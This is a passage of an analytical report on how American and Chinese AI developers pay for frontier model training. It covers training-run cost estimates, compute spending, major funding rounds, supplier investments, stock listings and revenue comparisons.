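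Beijing has tried to fix some of this. Central guidance from early 2025 relaxed the local reinvestment rules and called for funds to tolerate some losses, according to Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025). The venture guidance fund has no local reinvestment requirement, and the finance ministry says it will not judge the fund on the losses of one project or one year. It is too early to tell whether local officials and managers will behave differently.

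Herding may be the most expensive problem. When Beijing names a priority, local governments, private funds and founders all move towards it. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40 percent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Investors and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and many of the centres later stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Under national trial rules posted in January 2026, government investment funds are to avoid copycat competition and crowding out private money.

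Wang accepts that much of this money is wasted but argues that it can still build the industry China wants. Her main example is electric cars. About 500 Chinese ventures started between 2015 and 2019 with help from subsidies and tax breaks, and roughly 400 of them later closed. Investors as a group may have done badly, but the surviving companies came out of the price war with very low costs, and in 2025 BYD sold 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

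She sees the same pattern in AI. Competition among Chinese developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90 percent, and use of models on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times the total for 2024. Low prices also help Chinese companies find customers abroad.

The argument is persuasive for robots and for products built on existing models, where many companies can experiment cheaply and the best can expand. It is weaker for frontier training, which requires a lot of compute in one place. If 100,000 chips were shared equally, 130 developers would have about 770 each, while five would have 20,000 each. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called the rush to build models "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

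It is also unclear how much guidance funds contributed to the AI price war. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all took part, and they could pay for their models from their other businesses. American investors have crowded into AI too, without a government plan to follow.

Kwan also argues that officials can recognise a technology that already exists and pay companies to catch up, but are poor at choosing unproven ideas. This weakness mattered little once it was clear from ChatGPT what to build, but it would matter more if Chinese developers reached the frontier and had to decide what to try next.

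## What does training at the frontier cost, and how have US startups paid for it?

The final training run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. The largest runs today probably cost between several hundred million dollars and $2 billion. The final run is a small part of the cost of competing, because the experiments behind a model cost far more. Anthropic's total compute bill is now close to $40 billion a year. American startups have paid such bills largely with investors' money, much of which came from cloud companies, chip makers and sovereign wealth funds rather than venture funds.

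### Where a developer's money goes

A developer has to pay for compute to run experiments, train models and serve users. It also pays for staff and data, including licensed text and examples that experts write or grade.

The most useful public breakdown comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The news site AIgazine, which summarised Epoch AI's work, puts OpenAI's total compute spending at about $7 billion.

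| Use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Cost ($ billion) | Percentage of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | 0.5 | 7 |
| Experiments and other research | 4.5 | 64 |
| The rest, presumably mostly serving users | 2 | 29 |

Epoch AI worked from press reports about OpenAI's spending and its own estimates of what each model took to train. It counted only the run that produced the released version as training. Other research includes the smaller runs that developers use to test a plan beforehand and the compute that OpenAI used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by models. The compute bill therefore already includes part of the cost of data.

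The final training run's share of development compute can vary considerably between models. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development probably took more overall, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025. Compute used in final runs can therefore be a poor guide to trends in the total cost of frontier development.

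Anthropic's stock market filing gives firmer and more recent figures. Compute and infrastructure made up just over half of its operating expenses of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that compute went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Compute for serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, while revenue was $16.3 billion.

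Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compute was the largest expense, at nearly $10 billion. A programme that matches employees' donations took another $2 billion, which left about $5.5 billion for staff, data, sales and everything else.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and that spending is increasing fourfold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

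### How to estimate the cost of a run

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a training run is to multiply the number of chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both figures for DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and the report assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip.

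| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which the model learns from 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, which teaches it to answer usefully | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek ran the job on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Dividing the total hours by 2,048 gives about 1,361 hours, or 57 days.

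When a developer owns its chips, analysts usually estimate the cost of a training run by spreading the chips' purchase price over their working life and counting the share for the hours the run used. Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford used this method for models from many developers in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They multiplied chip-hours by the depreciated cost of the hardware, added 23 percent for the network that links the chips, and then added the cost of energy.

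Suppose each of DeepSeek's chips cost $40,000, including its share of a server, and would last four years, or 35,040 hours. The hardware then costs $1.14 an hour, or $1.40 with the network. Ten cents for electricity brings this to $1.50, and the whole run comes to about $4.2 million. (This assumes that the chips are always busy. If they stood idle a quarter of the time, the hardware cost per useful hour would be a third higher.)

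Either way, the result is much less than what DeepSeek would need up front. Buying and connecting 2,048 chips at these prices would cost about $100 million, 18 times DeepSeek's figure for the run. The run uses only two months of the chips' four-year life, but a developer without $100 million has to find someone willing to rent it the chips.

Rental prices are less representative of what developers pay, but they make it easier to compare models over time. By that measure, the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.1. At that rate, costs rise about 100-fold in five years, but the ends of the interval give about 40-fold and 290-fold, which makes long extrapolations from this trend unreliable.

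American developers do not publish chip-hours for their flagship models. GPT-4.5's final training run cost about $400 million, according to AIgazine's summary. If costs have kept growing at their earlier rate since then, the largest runs reached $1 billion in early 2026 and about $2 billion by the end of the year.

The estimate from Anthropic's accounts is lower. If two-thirds of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to research, and final runs took a tenth of that, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic spent about $600 million on final runs in that period. That sum may have covered several models. Both estimates depend on old ratios that may no longer hold, and both are too imprecise to rank the developers by the cost of their best model.

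### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's figure covers only one successful training run, calculated at an assumed rental price for the chips. It drew worldwide attention in January 2025, when the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many people mistook the figure for the cost of building a competitive AI laboratory.

The technical report states that the $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, data, the purchase of the cluster and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek had its own cluster, so it probably never paid anyone that amount for the run.

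Much of the shock at DeepSeek's figure came from comparing it with spending that covered different things. OpenAI's research compute bill for 2024 was about 900 times larger, but a fairer comparison is with the final training run of GPT-4.5, which cost about 70 times as much. GPT-4.5 used far more computation, so most of that 70-fold difference reflects how much computation each company chose to buy, and only some of it reflects efficiency.

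There is little reason to doubt the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the model's size and standard formulas to estimate that the run took about 2.5 million. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a much lower price per hour than DeepSeek did.

American developers can train models of this kind just as cheaply. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). At $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which doesn't include the other costs of building OpenAI. Apertus, an open Swiss model, took about 6 million hours on newer chips.

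Some published figures cover even less. In the same table, the $0.53 million listed for M1, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips and excludes all earlier pretraining.

V3's full development cost is harder to estimate. If the final run used a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as at OpenAI, the total would be about $56 million before salaries. It could have been lower, since DeepSeek could learn from the leading labs and may have needed fewer experiments. It could also have been higher, since OpenAI's $500 million covered several models.

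A single training run is therefore relatively easy to finance. Even $400 million is a third of one percent of OpenAI's largest funding round. Startups need far more money to run years of experiments while reserving enough compute to train the next model and serve the current one.

### Who paid for OpenAI

American developers have raised most of their money in a few rounds. The OpenAI figures for 2024 and 2025 come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).

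| Company | Date | Amount raised ($ billion) | Value of the company afterwards ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | 40 | 300 |
| xAI | Early 2026 | 20 | |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 30 | 380 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 122 | 852 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | 65 | 965 |
| Anthropic (stock market listing) | November 2026 | 81.3 | about 1,300 |

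OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 by selling about 14 percent of itself. That was 1.6 times what all American venture funds raised from their limited partners in 2025.

Three companies committed 90 percent of the money in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, while the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The payments news site The Paypers reports that individuals investing through their banks put in more than $3 billion.

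That leaves less than $9 billion, or about 7 percent of the round, for everyone else. This group included Microsoft, Singapore's state-owned Temasek, the venture firm Sequoia, and large asset managers such as Fidelity. According to Converge Digest, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX were among the co-leads. Venture firms supplied only part of this remainder, and even all of it would be small compared with Amazon's contribution.

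OpenAI did not receive all $122 billion at once. Amazon paid only $15 billion at first, and SoftBank spread its share over three payments until October, according to The Information. Amazon's remaining $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Excluding that $35 billion would raise China's venture capital ratio for that quarter only from 8 to 10 percent.

### How Anthropic moved from investors to customers

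Anthropic relied on investors in 2025. It spent $2.3 billion on compute in the first half, twice its revenue, according to EconoTimes. It lost $42 billion over the full year, but Dina reports that $34 billion of this was an accounting charge. Investors therefore covered at most about $8 billion of losses from the business itself.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered its compute costs. The company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and more than $2 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It still raised $95 billion in two private rounds in 2026.

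Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, then $65 billion in May at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the May round, and the co-leads included GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund. Cloud companies supplied only $15 billion of that round, all of it promised earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon. Quartz (2026) reports this split and the February valuation.

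Cloud companies supplied 23 percent of this round, whereas Amazon alone promised 41 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may receive more, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, has pledged it up to $40 billion if it meets performance targets, according to the news site Catenaa.

Anthropic has taken this money without giving its suppliers much control. Its "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company set up by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

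In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). TMTPost's higher figure of $107.3 billion may include shares sold by existing owners, whose proceeds do not go to the company. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). That was well below the $1.8 to $2.0 trillion that Tully had described as the expected range in October, but a third above its May valuation.

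Even a profitable developer benefits from a large cash reserve, because the reserve helps it sign long contracts, which make compute cheaper. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, about half its compute bill. According to the amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), this compute "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. The extra cost helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

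If short-term compute costs 50 percent more than compute under a long contract, a developer that cannot sign long contracts would get only two-thirds as much for its money. A company with too little capital to reassure suppliers may therefore pay higher prices from a smaller budget.

Anthropic's contract commitments came to about $895.4 billion in its amended filing of November 2026, up from roughly $800 billion in the October version, and some run for as long as 20 years. Tully counts $630 billion in seven large contracts, $441 billion (70 percent) of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

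### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company xAI raised $20 billion in early 2026. Together with OpenAI's $122 billion and Anthropic's $30 billion, this makes up the $172 billion that TMTPost counted for the three companies in the first quarter. xAI then merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described SpaceX as xAI's owner by early June. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public later that month.

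xAI can now draw on the cash and borrowing power of a large listed company, so it no longer needs venture rounds of its own. It also benefits from a rival's spending. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. SpaceX then reported its first profit as a public company, which the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, attributes to its AI business.

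### Why suppliers invest in their customers

A cloud company can afford to invest more in a developer than a venture fund can, because some of the money comes back. Suppose it buys $10 billion of shares and the developer spends all of that on renting the cloud company's computers. If providing the computers costs the cloud company $6 billion, it has paid a net $6 billion for shares that would cost a venture fund $10 billion. It also gains a customer that may spend much more later.

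Chip makers have a similar incentive. OpenAI's deal with Nvidia and Amazon committed it to using Nvidia's next generation of chips and greatly expanded its partnership with Amazon's cloud business, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more with three of its shareholders than they have invested in it. Parekh's figures from the draft filing show commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft. These total $252 billion, almost 1.8 times the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised from all its investors before it went public.

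Suppliers are also starting to lend. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will fit out data centres that other companies build and run for it. Forlini reports potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Together, these sums exceed what American venture funds raised in 2025, but venture capital statistics would not normally count them because the suppliers are not buying shares.

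These arrangements make suppliers and developers more dependent on each other. If OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay its bills, a cloud company could lose its investment and one of its largest customers at once, and might be left with data centres it had built for that customer. Developers are also at risk because their suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell competing AI products. Anthropic warns in its filing that these companies could put their own need for compute first or learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders, which is one reason it wants its own data centres.

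## How have Chinese AI developers paid for training?

Until 2026, most of the money behind China's leading models came from profitable businesses. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent paid for theirs out of earnings from advertising, shopping and games, and a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's. Investors also backed a handful of independent startups, but PitchBook recorded no round of more than $1 billion for any of them from 2023 to 2025.

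Funding for Chinese AI developers grew greatly in 2026. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two rounds, Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong, and China's big technology companies were on course to double their capital expenditure. American developers still had far more to spend. The largest Chinese round in the first half of the year was 6 percent the size of OpenAI's.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. High-Flyer financed DeepSeek from its start in 2023, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). DeepSeek therefore had no outside shareholders waiting to sell their shares, and was cheap to run by American standards. *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍* (张, 2026) reports that in 2025 DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($167 million) on renting servers and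 buying chips, and lost 935 million yuan.

PitchBook nevertheless lists a $700 million venture deal for DeepSeek on 14 August 2025, in the table of large deals that Tng and George publish, but the entry is probably wrong. Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, calls the June 2026 round the company's first from outside investors. Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, writes that DeepSeek had run for three years on Liang's own wealth. The sum also looks too large, at more than four times what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure that year.

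PitchBook may have recorded a rumour, or money that Liang put in himself. Removing the entry would lower PitchBook's 2025 total for Chinese AI startups from $10.5 billion to $9.8 billion, which hardly changes the comparison with the United States.

Liang changed his mind about outside money in the spring of 2026. According to a report in The Information, cited by Dina, he did so because of Anthropic's April preview of Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Liang concluded that matching it would take far more data and compute.

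DeepSeek's first round closed on 16 June and raised 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The table's June contributions come from 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek首轮融资完成，传梁文锋砸200亿“一票独大* (2026), plus 1 billion yuan from the national AI fund. The October contributions are the percentages in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* multiplied by the reported total.

| Kind of investor | June 2026 (billion yuan) | October 2026 (billion yuan) |
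|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | none reported |
| Technology and industrial companies | 21 | 44.2 |
| Venture and other investment firms | 9 | 28.0 |
| State investors | 1 | 28.5 |
| Others | | 4.8 |
| Total | 51 | 105.5 |

Liang supplied about two-fifths of the money raised in June, so outside investors contributed about 31 billion yuan ($4.5 billion). Venture statistics include the full $7.4 billion. The largest outside investors were Tencent, with 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and its investment arm, with 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG put in about 3 billion each.

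Liang gave up almost no control of DeepSeek. According to 钛媒体, every investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang holds, give up its voting rights and keep its shares for five years. Liang had already raised his personal stake from 1 to 34 percent and held all the voting rights. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that in May he repeatedly told investors he still meant to pursue artificial general intelligence.

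These terms are nearly the opposite of a redemption clause, because DeepSeek's investors promised to keep their money in the company. Very few Chinese startups could negotiate that.

DeepSeek began a second funding round almost immediately. It first sought 50 billion yuan, then about 100 billion, and reportedly raised 105.5 billion ($15.7 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

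DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount it raised, but we can check it using company registration records, which show that Tencent's affiliates supplied about 9.6 percent of the money. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, puts Tencent's contribution at 10 billion yuan, which implies a round of about 104 billion yuan.

Venture firms supplied 26.5 percent of the money in DeepSeek's October round, compared with at most about 7 percent of the $122 billion in OpenAI's largest round. Most of the money in both rounds came from outside the venture industry.

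钛媒体 gives two reasons for doubling the target. The price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million to about 19 million yuan, and DeepSeek wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst. The company plans to spend the money on training, computing infrastructure and recruitment, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). It is also building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia.

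Its spending had already jumped. From January to July 2026, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure, nine times as much as in all of 2025. Revenue over the same months was 475 million yuan. After the direct costs of serving customers, about 212 million of that remained, enough to cover 2 percent of the infrastructure bill. (The net loss was only 715 million yuan, presumably because accountants spread the cost of purchased chips over several years.)

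At that monthly rate, the October money alone would last more than five years, so DeepSeek either plans to spend much faster or is keeping a large part in reserve.

### Moonshot, StepFun and the developers that cut back

Other Chinese startups had to rely on investors from the start. The table shows their largest rounds in PitchBook's data. KPMG is the source for StepFun's second round.

| Developer | Date | Amount raised ($ billion) | Valuation afterwards ($ billion) |
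|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | February 2024 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| MiniMax | March 2024 | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| Baichuan | July 2024 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| StepFun | January 2026 | 0.57 | |
| Moonshot | January 2026 | 0.7 | 10 |
| StepFun | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | |

Moonshot's early funding came largely from Alibaba, which provided part of it as credits for its own cloud service. Credits are nearly as good as cash for a developer that would have spent the cash on compute anyway. But the developer can't pay researchers with them, and it depends on one supplier's chips and prices.

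Alibaba's credits resemble the arrangements between American developers and their cloud suppliers, but on a much smaller scale. They suggest that such circular financing did exist among China's internet giants, although Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, saw no sign of it in December 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*.

Moonshot's bargaining position then improved quickly. It had to sell 40 percent of itself to raise $1 billion in 2024, but only 7 percent to raise $700 million in January 2026. Its valuation rose from $10 billion early that year to $20 billion in May, $35 billion in July and $50 billion in October, according to TMTPost. Selling another 7 percent at the October valuation would raise $3.5 billion.

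StepFun raised about $3.1 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as Moonshot's two rounds in the table combined. StepFun's valuation is less well documented.

A large funding round in 2024 did not determine which developers kept competing to build frontier models. Baichuan raised slightly more than MiniMax that year, at a similar valuation, but later narrowed its work to medicine while MiniMax kept developing general models. 01.AI, a startup founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training very large models and turned to products for businesses.

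Part of the explanation is probably that $700 million no longer pays for much training. TMTPost puts the cost of training one frontier model at close to $1 billion, and a developer has to train a new one within a year or so. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models for free, so a company with customers but little capital can build on them instead of paying to train its own.

### Listing early in Hong Kong

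Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax each raised a little over half a billion dollars by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both were losing money at the time and spent several times their revenue on research.

An American developer in that position would normally have stayed private and sold shares to growth funds, sovereign wealth funds and cloud companies. Few investors in China could invest that much before 2026. Going public let Zhipu and MiniMax sell shares to many smaller buyers, including mutual funds and individuals, who rarely join private rounds.

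A stock market listing also lets early investors exit by selling their shares once a lock-up period ends, so they have less reason to demand their money back from the founders. The company can raise more money by issuing new shares, often within days, without negotiating a full venture round.

The drawback is that the price of those new shares depends on investor sentiment. For example, a listed developer worth $20 billion could raise $1 billion by issuing new shares equal to 5 percent of its existing shares. If its share price halved first, it would have to issue 10 percent to raise the same amount.

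In the summer of 2026, the lock-ups ended for investors who had bought before the listings, and the market values of both companies then fell sharply, according to 钛媒体. DeepSeek wanted a reserve partly because of that fall.

DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a section of the stock exchange for technology companies. It has hired CITIC Securities and chosen a finance chief, China Money Network reports. It hopes to list in 2027, about a year after its first outside funding round, while American startups typically wait much longer after theirs.

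Listings of this kind partly reflect a shortage of private capital, though they are sometimes taken as a sign of strength. China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026) attributes the early listings to an urgent need for money.

### How much customers pay

Revenue pays for a growing share of training at American AI developers, but very little at Chinese ones. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated annual recurring revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) for the main developers in September 2026. China Money Network reports the figures.

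| Developer | Annual recurring revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Zhipu | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 |

The two American companies together earned ten times as much as the six Chinese ones. The Chinese figures include both estimates and numbers that companies gave investors, and all of them go out of date quickly. DeepSeek's revenue, for instance, doubled to an annual rate of $1 billion in about three months, according to 钛媒体.

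Low prices explain part of the difference. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the price of its best model from 87 cents to as much as $3.96 per million tokens of output. Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 5. After direct costs, DeepSeek still kept 82.9 percent of what outside developers paid it, 张 reports, so its low prices do not mean that it sells at a loss, but it sells too little to pay for its research.

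### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

The largest Chinese technology companies can spend far more than any startup. ByteDance plans capital expenditure of up to $70 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, which summarises a report from the rating agency Moody's. That is three times what DeepSeek raised across both its rounds. ByteDance also raised $3 billion from investors in the second quarter of 2026, which would cover only about 4 percent of the plan.

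Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) over three years, or about 127 billion a year. It has since sped up, with capital expenditure of 67.7 billion yuan between April and June 2026, according to Lee. Tencent spent 59 billion yuan in the same quarter and prepaid another 51 billion for AI-related purchases, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026).

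Recent estimates put Chinese companies' spending at 13 to 18 percent of American companies' spending. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) also reports the Moody's figures.

| Who estimated | Year | Chinese companies ($ billion) | US companies ($ billion) | China as a percentage of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Group | 2025 | 57 | 425 | 13 |
| Capital Group | 2026 | 118 | 791 | 15 |
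| Moody's | 2026 | 140 | over 785 | about 18 |
| Rhodium Group | 2026 | 139 | about 800 | 17 |
| Moody's | 2027 | 165 | close to 1,000 | about 17 |

Moody's and Rhodium Group agree closely, which is a little surprising because they count different companies. Rhodium Group includes Huawei, the three state-owned telecom companies and several data centre operators, and it tries to count only AI infrastructure. It forecasts $193 billion for 2027, which is higher than Moody's forecast.

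Forecasts of Chinese AI spending have risen very fast. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest a little over $70 billion in AI in 2026, according to Lee, but ByteDance alone may now spend that much.

These companies use only part of their new data centres for training. The rest serves their own users and cloud customers, including startups such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Capital expenditure therefore shows how much a company could spend on training, but is a poor guide to how much it does spend.

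### Signs of strain

Several news articles in November 2026 described Chinese developers as struggling to raise enough money. The figures in these articles came from the Rhodium Group report, which Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright had published in September.

Tian and Wright's main evidence is a fall in free cash flow, the cash that a business generates minus its capital expenditure. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Much of their cash comes from shopping and advertising, which depend on Chinese household spending, and that spending has been growing more slowly.

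American companies had a similar problem. The free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle dropped from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. But they borrowed $163 billion in those six months, mostly by selling long-term bonds. Chinese companies have relied on bank loans and new shares and have not yet turned to the bond market. Alibaba sold $10.2 billion of new shares after its net profit fell 75 percent in the second quarter.

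Tian and Wright conclude that China's expansion probably depends on the stock market staying strong. They do not expect the state to replace the lost funding if the market weakens, since even a more aggressive state programme would probably favour chips over model developers.

In the United States, by contrast, financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute, according to Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

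DeepSeek's October round is the best evidence against the pessimistic view. It came after Rhodium Group's report, and demand was strong enough for the company to double its target. State-owned companies also contributed a large share, which fits poorly with the expectation that the state would stay away from model developers. China Mobile and an entity under CITIC Securities each contributed about 7.7 percent, or roughly 8 billion yuan.

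Weaker companies have had a much harder time raising money, as investors favor a few leaders over potential challengers. Investors told TMTPost that most mid-ranking startups now need 6 to 12 months to close a round and often have to accept a lower valuation. In the third quarter, deals of more than 1 billion yuan rose from about 4 to 13 percent of all deals, while those under 10 million yuan fell to about 9 percent, from 26 percent a year earlier.

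Borrowing is not much of an alternative for startups. Yap (2026) argues in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* that private lenders prefer large or established companies and that China's state banks face rising bad loans elsewhere. Yap runs the Asian business of a financing firm and so has an interest in the search for new kinds of funding, but the point about lenders is hard to dispute, because a developer with heavy losses and rented chips has little to offer as security.

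### From the venture pool to a training budget

Multiplying four numbers gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference in training budgets comes from China's smaller venture pool. The numbers are the size of the pool, the share that goes to AI, the share of AI money that goes to the largest round by a model developer, and the share of that round spent on research compute (training runs and experiments).

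For 2025, the calculation compares OpenAI's $40 billion round with an upper limit of $567 million for a Chinese model developer's round. That limit is the size of the smallest of the ten largest AI deals that PitchBook recorded between 2023 and April 2026. If the doubtful DeepSeek entry is excluded, none of those ten was a 2025 round by a Chinese model developer.

The 2026 data cover only the first half of the year because comparable Chinese totals stop in June. The funding rounds are OpenAI's $122 billion and DeepSeek's $7.4 billion. AI's share of Chinese investment is assumed to be 43 percent, which was its share of venture capital and private equity in the first nine months.

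The last number is the least certain. In Anthropic's accounts, just over half of operating expenses went to compute, and more than two-thirds of that compute went to research, which suggests about 35 percent. The calculation uses this figure for both countries.

| | China, 2025 | US, 2025 | China, first half of 2026 | US, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture pool ($ billion) | 54.1 | 319.2 | 57.6 | 413.8 |
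| AI's share (percent) | 19.6 | 65 | 43 | 86 |
| Largest developer round as a share of AI money (percent) | 5.4 | 19.3 | 30 | 34 |
| Size of that round ($ billion) | 0.57 | 40 | 7.4 | 122 |
| Part spent on research compute (percent) | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Research compute it could buy ($ billion) | 0.2 | 14 | 2.6 | 43 |

The American developer could buy about 70 times as much research compute as the Chinese developer in 2025 and about 16 times as much in the first half of 2026. Dividing each American number by its Chinese counterpart shows where the advantage came from.

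| Factor | American advantage in 2025 | American advantage in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture pool | 5.9 times | 7.2 times |
| AI's share | 3.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Largest round's share | 3.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Part spent on research compute | none assumed | none assumed |

The size of the pool was the largest single factor in both periods, but in 2025 the other two combined mattered more. If China's pool had been as large as America's and nothing else had changed, OpenAI's round would still have been 12 times as large as the biggest Chinese one. In 2026 the same change would have left a gap of only 2.3 times, because Chinese investors had begun to concentrate their money on AI, and on one developer, almost as heavily as American investors did.

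The first and third factors are not fully independent, because OpenAI's round, which made up 29 percent of the American pool in the first half of 2026, raises both. Without the largest round in each country, the American pool would still have been 5.8 times as large as the Chinese pool.

Even a large error in the assumption about research compute would change the result little. If DeepSeek spent all of its June round on research compute and OpenAI spent 35 percent of its money on it, OpenAI would still have nearly six times as much. The timing of the comparison matters more, because DeepSeek's October round brings its total for the year to about $23 billion, or 19 percent of OpenAI's March round. Some of OpenAI's money is also conditional, and without Amazon's uncertain $35 billion, DeepSeek's total would be 27 percent of OpenAI's round.

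Anthropic and DeepSeek differ less in spending than in fundraising, partly because Anthropic has kept most of the money it raised in reserve. Anthropic spent about $1.5 billion a month on compute in the first half of 2026, roughly six times the approximately $235 million a month that DeepSeek spent on infrastructure from January to July. DeepSeek's figure includes chips that it will use for years, so the difference in compute used was probably larger.

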